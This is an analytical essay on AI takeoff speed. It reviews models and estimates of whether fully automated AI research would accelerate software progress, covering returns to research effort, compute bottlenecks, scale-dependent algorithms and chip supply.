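Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how large and how fast the acceleration would be. Their simulation begins when a company puts AI in charge of all its research. They define such AI as able to replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking at 30 times human speed. The company's compute stays fixed throughout.

The model has three main parameters: the initial speed-up, the returns to research effort and the distance to the limits of what software can achieve. A fourth, p, measures the effect of adding researchers. Doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p.

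| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to software limits, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of adding researchers, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up drew on several methods. Surveys of AI researchers suggested a speed-up of 10, 21 or 28 times, depending on the question. The takeoff forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, suggested five times for AI that was superhuman only at coding and 417 times for a superhuman AI researcher.

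A simple economic model estimated that progress would be about 15 times faster with 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times faster. It assumes that research labour and experiment compute contribute equally, so research effort is proportional to the square root of labour when experiment compute is fixed. Making every researcher think 30 times faster then speeds up progress by 30^0.5, or about 5.5 times. Having 30 times as many researchers helps less, because they duplicate some of one another's work. With λ, the parameter that accounts for this duplication, at 0.6, the exponent falls to 0.3 and the gain is about 2.8 times. Multiplying 5.5 by 2.8 gives about 15.

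Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of eight because less capable AI would already have sped up research and found some of the easier improvements.

The same assumption about experiment compute changes the formula for r. Because labour contributes only half of the research input, λ must be multiplied by a labour share, α, of 0.5. The returns become

r = λα / β

The median values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give r = 1.2. The estimated probability that r starts above 1 is about 60%. In the simulation, r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limits of software, so even a run that starts by accelerating must eventually slow and stop.

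The acceleration is gentler than the phrase "intelligence explosion" might suggest. If r is 2.5, roughly the median among cases where progress accelerates, software must double about five times for the pace of progress to double.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. They measured the results in years of overall AI progress at recent rates. They attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute, so matching three years of overall progress through software alone takes six years' worth of software progress.

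| | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years of AI progress | 57% | 41% |
| At least ten years of AI progress | 18% | 12% |

They round these to about 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and warn readers not to take more than one significant figure seriously. They conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been, and might be more than ten times as fast. They don't expect it to be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new kind of AI, because software would reach its limits first.

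Three years of progress is a large jump, about the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Davidson and Houlden equate it with a thousandfold increase in effective compute. They illustrate a millionfold increase, or six years of progress, with a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt about what more effective compute makes possible. A company could go from 30,000 expert-level AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed to 30 million superintelligent ones thinking at 120 times human speed.

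The simulated chances of a fast year depend more on the initial speed-up than on acceleration. Software must average six times its previous pace to fit three years of overall progress into one, and 20 times to fit ten years into one. Davidson and Houlden spread the initial speed-up evenly over a logarithmic scale from 2 to 32, so about 60% of their cases start above six times and about 17% start above 20. If progress kept its initial pace for a year, the probabilities would be almost the same as in the simulation.

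Acceleration matters much more for the four-month results. Without it, only about 21% of cases would fit three years of progress into four months, compared with 41% in the simulation. No cases would fit ten years of progress into four months, which would require a 60-fold speed-up. A takeoff lasting a few months therefore depends heavily on r being above 1, but one lasting about a year mostly requires a large workforce of AI researchers to be useful from the start.

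### How firm the numbers are

Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that guesswork and subjective judgement strongly influence its results. They are especially unsure about the limits of software. The model follows broad trends in research effort and software efficiency without representing how AI would find improvements. It cannot represent a radical breakthrough or a point where current methods stop working, so it probably understates the chance of both very large and very small accelerations.

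The assumption that doubling effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in the past could also be wrong. The gains might be smaller if developers have to spend much of their compute generating good training data, or larger if they find designs that make better use of extra compute.

Holding compute fixed makes the estimates more cautious, since companies would probably keep adding chips. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration from software alone at about 50%. The figure rises to about 75% if AI also designs better chips, and to about 90% if AI and robots build the chips as well. Those wider loops depend on hardware, so they provide less support for the claim that software alone can make takeoff fast.

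Davidson and Houlden are less cautious about experiments. They assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between research labour and experiment compute, so enough extra labour can always make up for fixed compute, though with diminishing returns. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that if the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort.

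The time needed to train new models makes little difference in Davidson and Houlden's framework. When they assumed that companies must spend some software gains on shortening training runs, the chance of three years of progress happening in one year stayed at 57%.

Eth and Davidson are less certain about the growth equation itself. Many technologies have improved exponentially as research or production grew exponentially, as the equation predicts, but Eth and Davidson call most of this evidence speculative or indirect. They accept that the pattern may be an artefact and that a different relationship could overturn their conclusions. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if hardware stayed fixed and people did nothing to prevent it.

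The three probability estimates (30–60%, about 50% and about 60%) are similar but far from independent. They rely on much of the same evidence about returns to research effort, and Davidson worked on two of the studies. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls this kind of evidence suggestive but highly uncertain, and mainly recommends experiments to measure the returns directly.

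All these estimates also assume people don't slow progress down. Davidson and Houlden exclude pauses to understand new systems, check their safety or assess legal risks. Such pauses would matter most in the fastest cases. If software doubles every 11 days, a one-month safety review lasts almost three doubling times.

### The approach to automation

The argument applies once AI can do all AI research, so it doesn't show how long AI takes to get there from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks. Forethought distinguishes how sudden the transition to AI-driven progress is from how large the initial speed-up is and how much progress accelerates afterwards. Each could be high or low regardless of the others. For example, AI could take over research gradually over ten years and then reach superintelligence in six months, making takeoff slow before full automation and fast after it.

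The boundary between the two periods is somewhat blurred, because AI research may be fully automated before all cognitive tasks are. If so, the software loop will start before full automation and could shorten the last part of the earlier period. Takeoff speed would then be partly decoupled from the compute requirement in that period too, but only once people are no longer necessary for AI research.

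A gradual approach to full automation might also weaken the loop. If earlier AI had already made research ten times faster, a system that made it 30 times faster would add only a threefold speed-up, and the earlier AI would already have found many of the easier improvements. Davidson and Houlden tested this with a version of the simulation that starts earlier. AI's contribution begins as a 10% boost to software progress and grows to the full initial speed-up over five years, while compute increases 4,096-fold.

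The chance of fitting three years of progress into one barely changed, at 59%, while the chance of fitting ten years into one rose from 17% in the comparison run to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute the rise to this version's higher returns and greater distance to software limits, which they chose to reflect its earlier starting point. The result suggests that a slow approach need not prevent a fast takeoff afterwards. It provides no evidence about how long the approach would take, because the five-year length was an input to the simulation.

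## The case that scarce compute keeps takeoff tied to hardware

Davidson and Houlden assume in their simulation that enough extra research labour can always make up for a fixed stock of chips. People who expect takeoff to depend on hardware reject this assumption. They accept that AI may one day do all AI research, but doubt that thinking can replace experiments. Researchers can rarely tell whether a new training method will work without training a model with it, which takes chips. Better planning can get more out of each experiment, but only up to a point, and each further improvement takes more experiments than the last.

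### Why more thinking may not be enough

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that software progress needs both research effort and data from experiments, and that more of one is worth little without more of the other. Any acceleration would therefore last only until developers needed more chips to run experiments, and obtaining chips takes physical work. AI could speed up that work too, but only if companies used it throughout the chip industry and probably in the industries that supply it. Erdil and Barnett agree that if software progress needed only research effort, a self-accelerating software loop would be about as likely as not.

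Experiment compute and software efficiency have both grown faster in AI than in other kinds of software, each by three to four times a year. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that experiments matter, but concedes that it doesn't show how far extra researchers could replace them. Epoch AI also observed in 2025 that programming libraries and AI coding tools had automated much of the work of research without a dramatic acceleration in science. That was before AI wrote most of the code at leading developers, so the observation is weak evidence about what full automation would do.

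Epoch AI also expects AI to take over much of the ordinary economy before it can replace researchers. It judged that only six of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job required abstract reasoning alone. The others involved work such as handling samples, using equipment and directing long studies. This argument is weaker for AI research, most of which happens on computers.

Others who doubt the software loop also expect AI to change the world a great deal. In the interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both formerly of Epoch AI, reject an intelligence explosion but expect the economy to double every year or two. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to its own development, but friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

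### Where the ceiling comes from

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can only partly replace each other, known as a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and α (alpha) is the weight on compute. If K and L both start at 1, today's pace is also 1. The parameter ρ (rho) determines how easily labour can replace compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), equals 1/(1 − ρ), so it is below 1 whenever ρ is negative.

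A negative ρ produces a ceiling. If ρ is −0.5, for example, L^ρ equals 1 divided by the square root of L, which shrinks towards zero as the number of researchers grows. The term for labour disappears and the term for compute remains, so the pace can never exceed

maximum Y = α^(1/ρ) × K

With equal weights, α is 0.5. If ρ is −0.5, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2), or 4 times today's pace. If ρ is −0.2, it is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times. Without more compute, adding AI researchers cannot push progress past that limit, however many are added. In this formula, greater intelligence or speed counts only as more labour.

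The table shows how the pace rises towards each ceiling as labour increases and compute stays the same.

| Research labour | ρ = −0.5 (σ ≈ 0.67) | ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 6 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 3.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 4.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 32 | no limit |

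The first row helps explain why the dispute is hard to settle. Doubling the workforce has almost the same effect in all three cases, but the effects of a millionfold increase differ by a factor of 250. According to Forethought, economists often estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold.

Epoch AI lacks a good estimate of σ for AI research, so it uses 0.7, a value from a study of American manufacturing. With equal weights, that puts the ceiling at five to six times today's pace. Epoch AI concludes that a software loop would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold. Direct measurement has not settled the question, since *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gets opposite answers from two versions of its model.

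### What the ceiling does to the loop

The ceiling also prevents lasting acceleration. Near it, research effort barely grows while ideas keep getting harder to find, so each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^β times as long as the one before, however well researchers work in parallel. That is 19% longer if β is 0.25, Davidson and Houlden's median, and 41% longer if β is 0.5.

How much this slows takeoff depends on how high the ceiling is. The next table assumes, as Davidson and Houlden do, that software had recently been doubling every three months. It also assumes that research reaches its ceiling on the first day of full automation. The table's times are therefore minimums for a developer whose stock of chips doesn't grow.

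| Ceiling | Improvement in software | Time if β = 0.25 | Time if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1,000-fold | 18 months | almost 5 years |
| 4 times | 1 million-fold | 10 years | about 150 years |
| 32 times | 1,000-fold | 2 months | 7 months |
| 32 times | 1 million-fold | 15 months | 19 years |

Software alone can't produce much progress if the ceiling is 4, but with a ceiling of 32 it could still produce a dramatic burst before hardware became decisive. The case for takeoff tied to hardware therefore requires σ well below 1, since a value slightly below 1 would only limit how far a fast takeoff goes. Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, partly because experiments may come to need less compute. Even so, it gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone will raise effective compute by five orders of magnitude in under a year.

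Scarce compute could prevent acceleration even without a ceiling. If σ is exactly 1, the returns to research effort still shrink in proportion to labour's share of the research input. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* considers a case where compute accounts for two-thirds of the input and labour for one-third. This cuts these returns about threefold, to below 1, so a software loop running on fixed compute slows down.

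Experiments also compete for chips with other parts of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI researchers need chips to run on, and that developers need more to train the next model. A shortage of chips for either purpose could weaken the loop even if experiments needed very little compute.

Time may impose a further limit. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that only so many researchers can work usefully at once. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

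AI experiments also contain steps that must happen in sequence. More chips let a developer run more experiments at once, but finishing each one sooner takes faster chips or some other technical advance. Trammell therefore adds to the growth model the technology for dividing up research and recombining the results. The usual conclusions about acceleration hold if this technology improves as quickly as the AI workforce grows, but acceleration is weaker or stops if it improves more slowly. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably cause a technological explosion, but says that hardly anyone has studied how fast this technology can improve.

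### Algorithms that work better at larger scale

The argument so far is about how many experiments a developer can run. Historical evidence suggests that software progress also depends on the size of training runs, because some of the best algorithms save much more compute in large runs than in small ones.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They replaced the newer components of a small transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains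 gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

They then added published estimates for three improvements they had not tested: better training data, better ways of splitting text into units, and "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. This brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a 290-fold gap.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing progress by training LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, the largest with 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. But the advantage of a modern transformer over a 2017-style one hardly changed with size.

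The researchers extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for training runs in 2023. At that scale, moving from the LSTM to the early transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Better balancing model size against the amount of training data cut it by another factor of 3.7, and all other changes contributed a factor of 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360, still 6.5 times below the earlier estimate. The first two gains, which both grow with scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

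In training runs of 10^16 FLOP, software progress might have yielded only about a 20-fold gain in total, less than the 32-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to hardware over ten years. Software progress outpaced hardware by a wide margin only for developers whose training runs kept growing.

Suppose a developer trains larger and larger transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design and never discovers anything new. Compared with an LSTM, its software seems to improve by 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with each larger run. But the software is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so by that measure it doesn't improve at all. If historical estimates of software progress include much of this apparent growth, they exaggerate how much researchers could achieve without more compute. Forecasters who rely partly on those estimates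 to infer the returns to research effort would then overestimate those returns too.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates the size of the effect using figures from the study's first version. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every seven months for developers whose training runs grew at the actual historical rate. For a developer restricted to 10^18 FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and almost all of that progress would have come from the transformer.

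*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports similar results from a small version of GPT-2. Three improvements that work at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5, whereas published estimates of the transformer's savings at large scale run from 10 to 50. Josephson also considers DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer had limited access to advanced chips. Its final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Software clearly made up for a great deal of hardware, but Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most valuable techniques work best at scale.

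An algorithm as important as the transformer might look unimpressive in small experiments, so AI-driven research with too few chips could miss it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limited compute could slow both the discovery of better algorithms and the benefits from them.

The study's numbers are less certain than the general pattern because they come from extending trends in very small models across several orders of magnitude. A small error in the LSTM trend would change the totals considerably. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many recent advances, and does not test the effect of better data. Most of the progress it measured comes from a single design change, which is weak evidence for a general law.

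Dependence on scale could even help a software loop that starts late. Forethought suggests that larger training runs may make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile. A loop that began when developers were training models with 10^32 FLOP might find many improvements that would have been useless at 10^27. If so, the past rate of progress at small scale is a poor guide to later progress, which could be faster or slower.

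### Takeoff at the pace of chip supply

If the ceiling binds, the growth of physical compute determines how fast software can improve. The research effort E in the growth equation is then some constant c multiplied by experiment compute K, which gives

growth rate of A = (c × K)^λ / A^β

Software keeps growing at a steady rate only if K^λ rises as fast as A^β. That requires

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of K

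When λ and β are equal, software efficiency grows as fast as experiment compute, which roughly matches what Epoch AI observed in recent years. Adding AI researchers can't raise this growth rate. A larger stock of chips raises it for a while, but the effect fades as ideas get harder to find, unless the stock keeps growing.

This makes takeoff speed depend on when full automation comes. Suppose λ and β are equal, experiment compute keeps the same share of all compute, and an effective compute gap of four orders of magnitude remains. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the total supply of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year in recent years. At that rate, effective compute grows about 11-fold a year and developers cross the gap in just under four years. At the slower long-run rates in Davidson's 2023 model, physical compute grows about 1.6-fold a year and effective compute 2.5-fold, so crossing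 the same gap takes ten years.

A high compute requirement makes the slower case more likely, because takeoff would start later and the investment boom could end first. Cunningham and colleagues list electricity, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on future compute. The same arithmetic applies after full automation, so the chip supply would also delay superintelligence.

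Takeoff speed still depends only indirectly on the compute requirement. It depends more directly on how fast the supply of chips is growing when AI takes over research, and a high requirement is only one reason that growth might have slowed by then. If a new way of making chips started another boom in the 2040s, takeoff could be fast even with a very high requirement.

### Automating the supply of chips

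The calculation above leaves out AI's effect on the growth of compute. AI that can do research on software can probably also help design chips, and a richer economy can buy more of them. Most people who doubt the software loop agree that AI will eventually speed up the whole economy. They disagree with the loop's supporters mainly about how much of the economy AI must automate first.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software can help engineers design better chips, and better chips help researchers improve software. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising, if these loops together are stronger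 than the drag from diminishing returns.

Cunningham and colleagues build on this model and show how to measure a loop's strength. For each step in a loop, they take the percentage rise in output caused by a 1% rise in input. They multiply these figures around each loop, then add the products for all the loops. Progress accelerates if a 1% improvement in software raises the absolute rate of improvement, dA/dt, by more than 1%.

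For example, suppose diminishing returns alone would leave the total at 0.6 and the software loop adds 0.3. The total is 0.9, so progress slows down. If a loop through chips and investment adds another 0.2, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up, though neither loop would have been enough alone.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which AI fully automates software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Within six years, the model reaches a singularity, the point where its equations give infinite output. The result does not require the widespread automation that Epoch AI considers necessary for speeding up chip supply. They also find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. The simulation implies that growth could accelerate sharply within those six years, not that output would literally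 become infinite.

Forethought likewise considers hardware loops more likely than the software loop to sustain acceleration. It estimates the chance of a loop doing so by itself at about 50% for AI improving software, 65% for AI improving chip technology, and 80% for AI expanding chip production.

These replies weaken the claim that scarce compute rules out explosive growth, but they do so by including hardware in the feedback loop. They offer less support for a takeoff lasting only months, since new chip factories take years to build. If takeoff has to wait for new factories, its speed will depend partly on how large the chip industry is and how quickly it can expand when AI takes over software research.

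## Whether returns to research effort outrun diminishing returns

A software loop can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if the returns to research effort, r, exceed 1. Full automation hasn't happened yet, so researchers estimate r from years when people did the research. Most central estimates for AI are above 1, but they come from a period when researchers' supply of compute was also growing fast, and correcting for that could push them below 1.

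### How researchers estimate r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In the growth equation,

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

a steady rate of progress requires research effort (E^λ) to rise exactly as fast as ideas get harder to find (A^β). It follows that

r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of E

These are continuous growth rates. If software efficiency triples every year while research effort doubles, efficiency grows at ln 3, or about 1.1, and effort grows at ln 2, or about 0.69, so r is about 1.6.

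This shortcut fails if progress isn't steady. When software progress is slowing, effort is growing too slowly to make up for the increasing difficulty, and the ratio overstates r. When progress is speeding up, the ratio understates r. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found in *Estimating Idea Production* that the shortcut probably overstates returns substantially in computer chess. With a detailed record of progress over time, researchers can fit λ and β without assuming a steady rate, but few fields have such a record.

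### Estimates for AI and other software

Chess has the best record of returns to research effort. When developers improve Stockfish, a free chess program, they estimate how much the change raises its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the 2024 study, the researchers converted each gain into the extra computing time needed for the same gain. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes.

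The resulting estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, only a little more than one standard error below 1. More testing was associated with faster progress, but according to the study, this is weak evidence that testing caused the progress. Developers might, for example, run more tests when recent changes have worked well.

In four other fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of software progress over several years. It started from a broad range of plausible values for r and updated it using that single data point. The median estimate of r was above 1 in all four, but Epoch AI gave more weight to chess because the chess data were better.

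*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applied the same method to three fields of AI, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Its central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

| Field and year of estimate | Measure of research effort | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess, 2024 | Tests of proposed changes | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
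| Computer vision, 2024 | Authors of papers | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2024 | Authors of papers | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Linear programming, 2024 | Authors of papers | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles), 2024 | Authors of papers | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Computer vision, 2025 | Papers | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2025 | Papers | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models, 2025 | Papers | 1.07 to 3.21 |

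The chess interval is calculated from the standard error. Only the intervals for SAT solvers and language models are entirely above 1. Because each field other than chess has only one data point, the results also depend on the range of values the researchers started from.

Research seems to yield higher returns in software than in most fields. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 0.32 for returns to research across the whole American economy, and got 0.25 when it tried to reproduce that figure.

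### From r to a tenfold acceleration

Chan and colleagues based their estimate of a tenfold acceleration within about a year and a half on Ho and Whitfill's results. The central estimates, averaged across the three fields, are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. λ exceeds β by 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.

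At that rate, progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. They assume that the first takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast software is making training more efficient. The nine doublings together take

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, software is about 500 times better and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

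The calculation assumes that AI does all AI research, that the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software quality, and that r stays constant. It ignores shortages of compute and data. It is conservative in one respect: it starts from today's pace, leaving out any initial speed-up from millions of new AI researchers. With Davidson and Houlden's median initial speed-up of eight times, the same nine doublings would take about two months.

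The λ value of 1.40 is a more serious problem, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should make the gain less than twofold. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic and attribute them to a lack of data, but hope that the ratio of λ to β is still about right.

Even if the ratio r is right, the timing depends on the difference between its two terms. For the same r, the tenfold acceleration takes 23 months if λ is 1 and 37 months if λ is 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use. The slower case takes 20 doublings, so software has to become a million times better before progress is ten times faster.

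### What the data on research effort miss

Counting papers in one field misses ideas that come from other fields. Modern language models depend on residual connections, which let information skip layers of the network, and Ho and Whitfill note that this technique owes much to computer vision. Adding every computer vision paper to the count would not solve the problem, since most have nothing to do with language models. Chan and colleagues point out that the omission distorts r only if effort in the missing fields grew at a different rate from effort in the counted field.

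Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate for language models, using OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. Growth in research effort is then the average growth of the two inputs, weighted by their shares of research spending:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Here 1.1 is the growth rate of training efficiency, 1.3 is the growth rate of OpenAI's spending on compute, and 0.85 is the growth rate of its staff. The weight on compute, 0.67, is the midpoint of two estimates. OpenAI's 2024 budget of $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries implies 0.59. A broader count that includes staff shares but excludes staff who don't do research gives about 0.75.

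This estimate has the opposite gap, because it leaves out everyone who works elsewhere. Staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than at AI companies, so including universities would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise r. But academic ideas may matter less to leading developers, since few academics can test them in large training runs.

Cunningham and colleagues use the same ratio and get an r of about 1, because they estimate that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year. The value of r depends heavily on the measure of software progress. The next table keeps their figure for research effort but uses other estimates of software progress that they collected.

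| What researchers measured | Software progress per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Initial training, central estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whole development process, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Whole development process, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Depending on which row is right, a software loop could either fade quickly or accelerate sharply.

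Research effort is also becoming harder to measure as AI does more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 OpenAI report that the share of the company's research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year. If software progress doesn't speed up to match, the true r is lower than the older data imply.

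### Compute that grew alongside labour

These estimates mostly measure the returns to increasing labour and experiment compute together, but a software loop with a fixed stock of chips increases only labour. If the elasticity of substitution is 1 and labour's share is one-third, Ho and Whitfill's correction for this lowers their central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and the estimate from OpenAI's inputs from 0.96 to 0.32. All the corrected estimates stay below 1 even if labour's share is one-half.

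The same correction reverses the result of the tenfold calculation. With a labour share of one-third, λ falls from 1.40 to 0.47, well below β, and each doubling takes about 46% longer than the last.

Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 already includes this correction. Their values of λ and β imply an r of 2.4 without the correction, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's three central estimates. Davidson and Houlden's forecast of acceleration therefore depends on the historical estimates being too low. That is possible, since most of those estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

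Growing compute may also have made software progress look faster than it was, which would inflate r. Researchers usually infer software progress from whatever improvement in AI extra training compute cannot explain. Cunningham and colleagues write the usual assumption as

C = A × T

where C is the capability of AI, A is the quality of its algorithms and T is training compute. They contrast it with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if training runs are large enough to use them:

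C = min(A, T) × T

The two formulas give identical results as long as A is smaller than T, so historical data might fit both. They differ if compute stops growing. If A and T both equal 1,000 and AI researchers then improve the algorithms a thousandfold, the first formula gives a thousandfold gain in capability, while the second gives none until developers have more compute.

The evidence that some algorithms work better at larger scale shows that the first formula is wrong, but it does not show that the truth is as extreme as the second formula.

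### Efficiency gains as a stand-in for better AI

The size of an automated workforce depends most directly on how much compute each AI researcher needs to run, but the estimates of r for AI mostly use the compute needed to train a model. The estimate for reinforcement learning instead uses the amount of practice a system needs.

Running and training efficiency have sometimes improved together. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to run leading image-recognition systems fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, while the compute needed to train them fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Running efficiency therefore doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16 months.

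The comparison is less clear for language models. Training efficiency doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. The amount of text a dollar could buy at a given level of performance doubled about every 3.6 months from late 2021, but partly because hardware got cheaper and profit margins fell. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of six months for the efficiency of both training and running models. Using six months instead of eight raises an estimate of r by a third.

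Measures of training efficiency also leave out much of what makes AI more useful. Eth and Davidson report that a single improvement made after initial training, such as better prompting or access to tools, often helps as much in a particular area as five times more training compute. They also point out that OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting an existing model to hold helpful conversations, an improvement that no efficiency measure captures well.

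Including these gains would probably raise r, but measuring intelligence directly might lower it. Ho and Whitfill think intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, but also that extra intelligence might be extremely valuable in research, which would strengthen the loop. Without a way to convert intelligence into a number of researchers, it is unclear how large the correction would be, or even whether it would raise or lower r.

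### Limits to parallel work

In the growth equation, λ allows for duplicated work but sets no limit on how many researchers can contribute at once. Economists developed the equation for whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill doubt that it still works when the research workforce grows by orders of magnitude within a few years.

Trammell's alternative model adds the technology for coordinating researchers, such as Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents share a project. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than poor coordination. If so, historical estimates of r contain little information about the limit from coordination, which would become important only after automation.

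As a simple case, suppose r is 1.4 and coordination, not the number of AI researchers, limits progress. When software quality doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If the number who can usefully work together also doubles, progress accelerates as it would without the coordination limit. If that number rises by a factor between about 1.6 and 2, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. At a factor of about 1.6 (2^(1/1.4)), software grows at a steady rate, and below that its growth slows.

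An r below 1 would still rule out acceleration from software alone, but an r above 1 would no longer guarantee it.

Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people at first. Trammell notes that copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records without years of training. This could bring a large one-off gain when AI takes over research. But identical copies share blind spots, so a hundred copies of one brilliant researcher may achieve less than two brilliant people who think differently. Trammell expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied.

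To measure how coordination improves, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

### Whether r would last until a late automation

Even when r is constant, each doubling of software efficiency takes more effort than the last, by a constant factor. Late automation would weaken the feedback loop only if the effort required grows faster than this, which would mean r falls.

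Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away (the middle of their range), r drops below 1 after software has improved about 70-fold.

The same assumption gives a rough idea of how delaying automation would affect r. Suppose r is 1.4 today and the limit is 15 orders of magnitude away. If software efficiency kept tripling every year, ten more years of human research would use up almost five orders of magnitude and lower r to about 0.95. Automation would then start an accelerating loop if it happened today but not if it happened ten years later.

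But a delay before automation uses up ideas only through the research done during it. Companies cannot keep doubling or tripling their research effort every year for decades, and software progress will slow when they stop. If total research effort grew only 100-fold before automation, software would improve about 360-fold and r would still be almost 1.2, whether this took ten years or forty. A long delay may therefore lower r less than its length suggests.

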